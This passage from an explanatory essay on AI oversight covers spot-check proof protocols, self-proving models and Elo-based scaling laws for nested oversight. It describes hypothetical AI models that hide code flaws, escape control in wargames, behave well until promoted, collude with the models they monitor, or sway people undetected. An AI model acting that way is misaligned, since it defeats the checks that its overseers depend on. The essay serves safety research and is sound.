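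| Robust answer, questions depend on earlier answers in d levels | Any prover | d/ε | d × D |
| Robust answer, either kind of question | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | A fixed number |
| Algebraic oracle, answer need not be robust | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | log n |

The two kinds of guarantee differ partly in how the prover commits to its list. In the more efficient protocol for robust answers, the prover sends a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the list. Many lists share any given fingerprint. A prover that could find two lists with the same fingerprint might wait for the verifier's picks and then reveal whichever entries would pass.

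In the second protocol in the table, the prover sends a much longer checksum. No two lists that are close enough to the correct one share a checksum, so the prover has no other list to switch to, however capable it is. The drawback is that the checksum gets longer as the number of judgements grows.

More computing power alone is unlikely to break a good hash function. Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. The greater danger is a mathematical shortcut, like those cryptographers found for older hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1. A model that can prove theorems that mathematicians can't might find another shortcut and not disclose it.

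In the complaints example, the bank can easily avoid this risk. A list of 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts takes up little more than a kilobyte, so the prover can send the whole list before the verifier picks, and the bank can count the verdicts itself. Cryptography becomes important when the list is too long to send or the computation is too long to repeat.

### Models trained to prove their answers

These theorems show that an honest prover can convince the verifier, but developers also have to train a model to do it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it usually gives a correct answer and then convinces a particular verifier that it is correct. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound.

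In this definition, soundness holds for every question and against every prover, including one that knows exactly how the verifier works. The model only has to prove its answers on average, over typical questions. This division is sensible because training can't guarantee that a model always succeeds, and a failure only leaves the bank without a usable answer. With an ordinary benchmark score, such as 90% average accuracy, a user can't tell whether the answer in front of them is right.

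Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors, using a small model with 6.7 million parameters and whole numbers up to 10,000. These answers are easy to prove. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, a prover can show that 6 divides both and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

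| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Examples of conversations that the verifier accepted | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same examples with intermediate steps added | 98.6% | 96.7% |

In the second row, a user who relied only on proved answers would have discarded 38.5 percentage points of correct answers. Adding intermediate steps reduced this loss to 1.9 points. So answering and proving the answer were quite different skills, at least for this small model.

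The experiment doesn't involve human judgement. Each verifier is specific to one task and needs a precise definition of the right answer. Such a definition exists for a greatest common divisor but not for good mortgage advice. In principle, developers could train a model in the same way to act as the prover in a spot-check protocol, with people answering the verifier's questions.

### From the theorems to real judgements

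Chen and colleagues prove theorems and report no experiments. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough and whether anyone can run the protocols efficiently.

Inconsistent human judgement could be a serious problem. In the theorems, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose the clerk changes the verdict 2% of the time when judging a complaint again. Even if a prover had reported the clerk's first verdicts perfectly, 500 checks would turn up about 10 differences. A verifier that rejects after any difference would almost always reject an honest list.

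The bank could allow a few differences, but a list with an extra 1% of false verdicts would produce only about 15. Chance could easily shift either count by three or four, so the bank would need several thousand checks to distinguish the lists reliably. Those checks would take up much of the time the protocol was supposed to save. Spot checks therefore seem most promising where people judge consistently and the answer would stay the same even if far more than 1% of the judgements were wrong.

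As in debate, the theorems don't protect against the clerk's systematic errors. Random selection does prevent the prover from steering the clerk towards the hardest cases, which a dishonest debater can do. But if the untrusted model also wrote the material the clerk is judging, such as a contract, it could fill it with things the clerk tends to get wrong.

The verifier also needs a description of the whole computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. The bank has such a description for counting justified complaints, but may not have one for deciding whether a new business strategy is wise. In a debate, the author can propose its own way of breaking the question down. Chen and colleagues leave it as an open problem whether a single prover could convince a verifier about a task that nobody knows how to describe step by step.

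## Can a large gap be crossed in small steps?

Developers could also try to strengthen the overseer, which so far has stayed the same while the untrusted model has grown stronger. A trusted model would check a slightly more capable one, and if that model passed, developers would promote it to check the next. The bank's old monitor would then never have to inspect the newest model's code, because the most recently promoted model would do so.

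Each successful promotion would give developers a more capable but still trustworthy monitor. Researchers call this approach bootstrapping or nested oversight. Whether it works depends partly on how often each check succeeds. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this rate in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

### Elo ratings for overseers

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it. They rate both players with Elo scores. If the overseer's score is O and the adversary's is A, then:

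P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. An overseer that trails by 200 points wins 24% of games, one that trails by 400 wins 9%, and one that trails by 800 wins 1%.

Each model has a general score and two scores for each game, one as overseer and one as adversary. The general score comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. To get the game scores, the researchers had every overseer play every adversary and found the scores that best fitted the results.

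They expected game scores to follow a curve that is flat, then rising, then flat again as general ability increases. A model below some minimum level can't play the game, just as a toddler can't play chess. Above that level, its game score rises in a straight line, and the slope is the number of game points it gains for each point of general ability. The curve flattens when the model plays so well that more ability can't help, as in noughts and crosses.

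They first tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by making the count 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. A model that has found this strategy can't play any better. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the results roughly followed the curve, with some deviations among the weaker models.

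### Four oversight games

The main experiments used games that resemble real oversight a little more closely:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's score as general ability rises | Adversary's score as general ability rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Play five villagers who must identify the one player secretly eliminating them | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Stays flat |
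| Hidden flaws in code | Notice that a program contains a deliberate flaw | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Rises | Stays roughly flat |

Engels and colleagues conclude that in a good oversight game, the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the adversary does.

The code game is closest to the bank's problem, and it has the most worrying slopes. But its overseers started with an advantage, since even the strongest adversaries didn't do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers. Stronger models wrote working flaws more often, but they weren't better at hiding them. The adversary's score may therefore rise more slowly once models almost always write a working flaw, unless they also learn to hide flaws better.

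Debate looks more promising. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, presumably because the same model argued both sides. On the fourth, neither score changed much with capability. Each set had only 20 questions, and other judge experiments had mixed results, which suggests that the outcome depends a lot on the particular models.

In the wargames, a third model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. This setup tests how well the AI can influence a story, which may have little to do with carrying out a real escape.

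### Why more steps help at first

In nested oversight, the first overseer checks a slightly more capable model, that model checks the next, and so on up to the target. If the target is 800 general points above the first overseer and there are n steps, each overseer faces an adversary 800/n points above it. Every overseer has to win, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

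Suppose both slopes are 1, and the target's game score as an adversary is 400 points above the first overseer's score. An adversary with the same general ability as the overseer would score 800 points less than the target, which is 400 points less than the overseer. The game therefore favours the overseer by 400 points when the two are equally capable, and each step uses up 800/n points of that lead. This gives:

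P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^(2/n − 1))]^n

| Steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 points behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | Level | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 points ahead | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 360 points ahead | 89% | 9% |

Going from one step to two makes each check so much easier that the chain is more likely to succeed, even though both checks have to succeed. Going from four to eight raises the overseer's lead by only 100 points and doubles the number of chances to fail. Eight steps would beat four only if each succeeded more than 87% of the time. The lead can't exceed 400 points however small the steps, so no check can succeed more than 91% of the time, and a chain of twenty steps is about as likely to fail as a single step.

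Small steps help only when the overseer has enough of an advantage over an equally capable model. Suppose the general gap and the game gap are both 400 points, so neither side has an advantage at equal ability. One step succeeds 9% of the time, but two steps succeed only 6%, because each overseer still trails by 200 points. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in this case. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about the general gap times 0.0058, or roughly nine for a gap of 1,500 points.

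Even the best chain in the table fails two times out of three. For a four-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each overseer would have to lead the model it checks by about 1,040 points. Developers would have to find games that favour the overseer far more than this one does, or give the overseer other advantages, such as access to the adversary's reasoning.

### The estimates for a 400-point gap

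Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed against a target 400 general points above the first overseer, with the best number of steps for each game. The estimates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for wargames, and they fall further as the gap widens.

Debate's 51.7% is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates. In the other three games, a player that acts at random almost never wins.

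In the code game, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, adding steps no longer helps because the adversary's faster-rising score has removed the overseer's advantage. In the other games, the overseer's score rises faster than the adversary's, so the best number of steps keeps growing with the gap.

These estimates are very uncertain. The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. The general scores of their 14 models spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a gap of 400 are extrapolated from smaller gaps. They also assumed that none of the curves would flatten. The adversaries were ordinary models following a prompt, not models that had become deceptive through training, and the hidden flaws were often obvious to people.

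Engels and colleagues tested only single checks and assumed that the steps in a chain are independent. Real chains could do better or worse than they estimated. If the overseers share blind spots, their failures will tend to occur together, so more chains will have no failures at all. But if each model is a slightly worse overseer than its general score suggests, because the previous model trained or checked it badly, the later steps will fail more often than estimated.

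Nobody seems to have published these measurements for newer models. The closest later evidence comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports bigger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size, which supports taking small steps. However, in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students did slightly worse when the training passed through intermediate sizes. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 76.8% at the end of such a chain and 77.7% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher. Longer chains also tended to end a little lower than shorter ones.

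Burns and colleagues had earlier found the opposite on chess puzzles, where intermediate steps helped. Both experiments measured how well skill passes from one model to another, and no model was trying to deceive its teacher. They suggest that some skill can be lost at each small step, but they don't show whether nested oversight would catch a scheming model.

### What promotion requires

The calculation assumes that a model is promoted whenever the overseer wins. But a win shows only that the adversary got nothing past the overseer in that game. Before developers let a model check its successor, they need evidence that the model itself is trustworthy. A scheming model could behave perfectly until its promotion and then approve a successor that shares its goals.

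Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and their tests catch 60% of scheming models and never flag an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is scheming falls only to 9%. If the tests catch just 10% of scheming models, because such models usually recognise the tests and behave well during them, a pass lowers the chance only to 18%.

The difference between control and trust came up in the discussion under Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). Clymer imagined an AI that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months. It creates a simulation that can work for six months, which creates one that can work for a year, and so on up to decades. A critic compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on, until the first group is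 supposedly in charge of a government.

Clymer agreed that the people at the start of the chain could not control the AIs at the end, which would be capable of acting against those people's wishes. He argued that trust could still pass along the chain, because each AI would honestly check that its successor wasn't faking good behaviour. Small errors might build up, but a varied group of AIs could notice and repair one another's faults. He accepted that this relies on the early AIs being honest, and said that ensuring their honesty is most of the problem people have to solve.

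Others asked what developers should do when they catch a model scheming. Training it to stop might only teach it to hide the signs. One suggestion was that developers use the test only to reject models, and train a new one in a different way after each rejection. In the example above, this would keep the risk for an accepted model at 9%, however many models they rejected first, provided the new methods were no more likely to produce schemers that the test misses. Training against the test could reduce the share of schemers it catches, which would make the risk much higher.

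The chain also needs a trustworthy model to start from, and even showing that a model is too weak to scheme well can be hard. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the ability. DeepMind assumed that it would oversee its internal AI systems at least as well as its human employees, and the reviewers objected that it had not demonstrated this. They cited the company's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

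Promotion is meant to produce more capable overseers, so at some point developers can no longer base their trust in a model on what it cannot do. They would then need positive evidence about what the model is trying to do, and would need to keep testing the promotion process. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that failures can persist from one model to its successors, and recommends checking whether oversight still works after each change to how models are improved.

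### Help that is both superhuman and trusted

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that overseeing a superintelligence will itself require safe access to superhuman work. A superintelligence could pursue strategies that people would not think of and would not recognise as dangerous even while watching them. People would need help from something that can anticipate these strategies or recognise them in time to block them.

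That help could come from trusted models, perhaps many weaker ones working together with people, or from untrusted ones. Carlsmith calls relying on untrusted models "extremely dicey", because they might collude with the model they are supposed to oversee. Developers can take precautions against collusion, but a superintelligence might defeat those precautions with strategies that people can't recognise either, so developers would need trusted superhuman help to make the untrusted help safe.

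He is more hopeful about restricting roughly human-level models, whose harmful strategies people may still be able to detect. These models could do research that makes the next generation safer. But he thinks developers need to learn to reliably shape models' motivations well before they build superintelligence. Until then, they can depend heavily on monitoring and restrictions.

This is a strong objection to a chain in which each model passes only because its overseer kept it under control. Such a chain might produce useful work at every step but never a more capable model that anyone has reason to trust. Carlsmith thinks restrictions still have some value at that point, because a model can be less inclined to try a harmful plan when the plan is less likely to succeed.

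### Can AI do the alignment research?

Developers may not know how to produce the evidence that promotion requires. One plan is to have AI help find out by automating alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), proposes aiming first for AI that does this research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks such AI is probably much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and that it would make the rest of the work much faster.

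He divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a clear number, and some resembles ordinary science, where experiments or mathematics can settle disagreements. In what he calls conceptual research, neither kind of check helps much, and people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He would automate the experimental work first, then use it to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual work.

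There is some evidence that the easier part is feasible. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* describes an Anthropic project in which AI models beat human researchers at an alignment task with a measurable score. The post suggests that people might have won if they had run as many experiments as the models did. But the ability to run more experiments is part of what makes AI researchers useful.

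Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about the harder part in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. The team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal. They consider a chain in which each AI agent helps produce a safety assessment of its successor, estimating the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the successor and have it help assess the next one.

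Bowkis and colleagues argue that this chain could fail even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People then have to judge how much these reveal about the real system, and their judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Agents that learn from human approval tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

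They give several reasons why AI research may contain errors that are harder to spot than those in human research. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. They may produce more work than people can review carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow. Agents with the same weights and training data are also likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

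Studies that each report accurate results can still add up to a misleading assessment. Suppose the chance that a new agent is scheming starts at 50%, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies reveal nothing. The overall chance of scheming is then about 5%, about fifty times higher. An assessment that overlooked the shared theory would make the agent look much safer than the evidence justifies.

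In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but AI developers may have deployed a dangerous agent before that happens, and that agent may be helping to assess its successor. Debate might help people examine individual studies, but Bowkis and colleagues say that existing debate protocols lack a satisfactory way to combine uncertain evidence whose errors are related.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised the related difficulty that a researcher can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing a particular idea, but can't confirm its claim that nothing is missing. A safety assessment depends heavily on the second kind of claim, since it has to establish that nobody has overlooked an important way for the model to be dangerous.

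Bowkis and colleagues don't show that these errors are inevitable. They propose testing for them on research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ended, and comparing the model's conclusions with those results. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check carefully. People would then have less to check, but the agents would still decide what to keep.

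### Promotion against the pace of the frontier

A chain of promotions also has to keep pace with the models it is meant to oversee. If a safe promotion can cross 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, developers would need one about every four months to match the frontier's trend of 14 points a year, and about every two months to match the 29 points a year that METR found for Anthropic's models. If each promotion took six months, the trusted model would fall another 4 points behind each year at the first rate and 19 at the second.

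The 5-point step is invented, because nobody has measured how large a safe step is, and index points don't convert into the Elo points that Engels and colleagues used. But the trade-off doesn't depend on the exact figure. Larger steps require fewer promotions but make each check harder, while smaller steps leave less time for each check.

Frequent promotions also give the chain more chances to fail. If each has a 2% chance of promoting a scheming model, the chance that none has done so falls to half after about 34 promotions. With 5-point steps, 34 promotions take about 12 years at the slower pace and 6 at the faster one.

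AI could speed up the checking, but it also speeds up the development of new models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by providing better monitoring tools, or widen it by producing more work to oversee. A company that has these tools may still decide not to use them because of the cost or delay.

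Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that capabilities research may also be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can measure a more capable model's performance or the money it earns, and they can usually recover from a failed attempt. Alignment research depends more on human judgement, and one failure could be permanent. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible, and he thinks limits on capability development are important even if automated alignment research succeeds.

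For cases where there isn't time for careful promotion, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) suggests handing safety research and strategy to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum capability needed for the job and not much smarter than top human experts. Such AIs would be less likely to scheme than more capable ones, but might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. At that speed, they would do over 30 weeks of human work while a person spent a week checking it.

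The hope is that AIs that start out trustworthy and wise enough would make each successor more so. Redwood's author isn't sure how easy it would be to reach that starting point, but guesses that if developers did, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small lead, such as a month, over other dangers. This estimate assumes that the first AIs in charge are not scheming, which sets aside most of the difficulty that Clymer and Carlsmith describe. The author would much prefer more time, which would also let developers test each model more thoroughly before promoting it.
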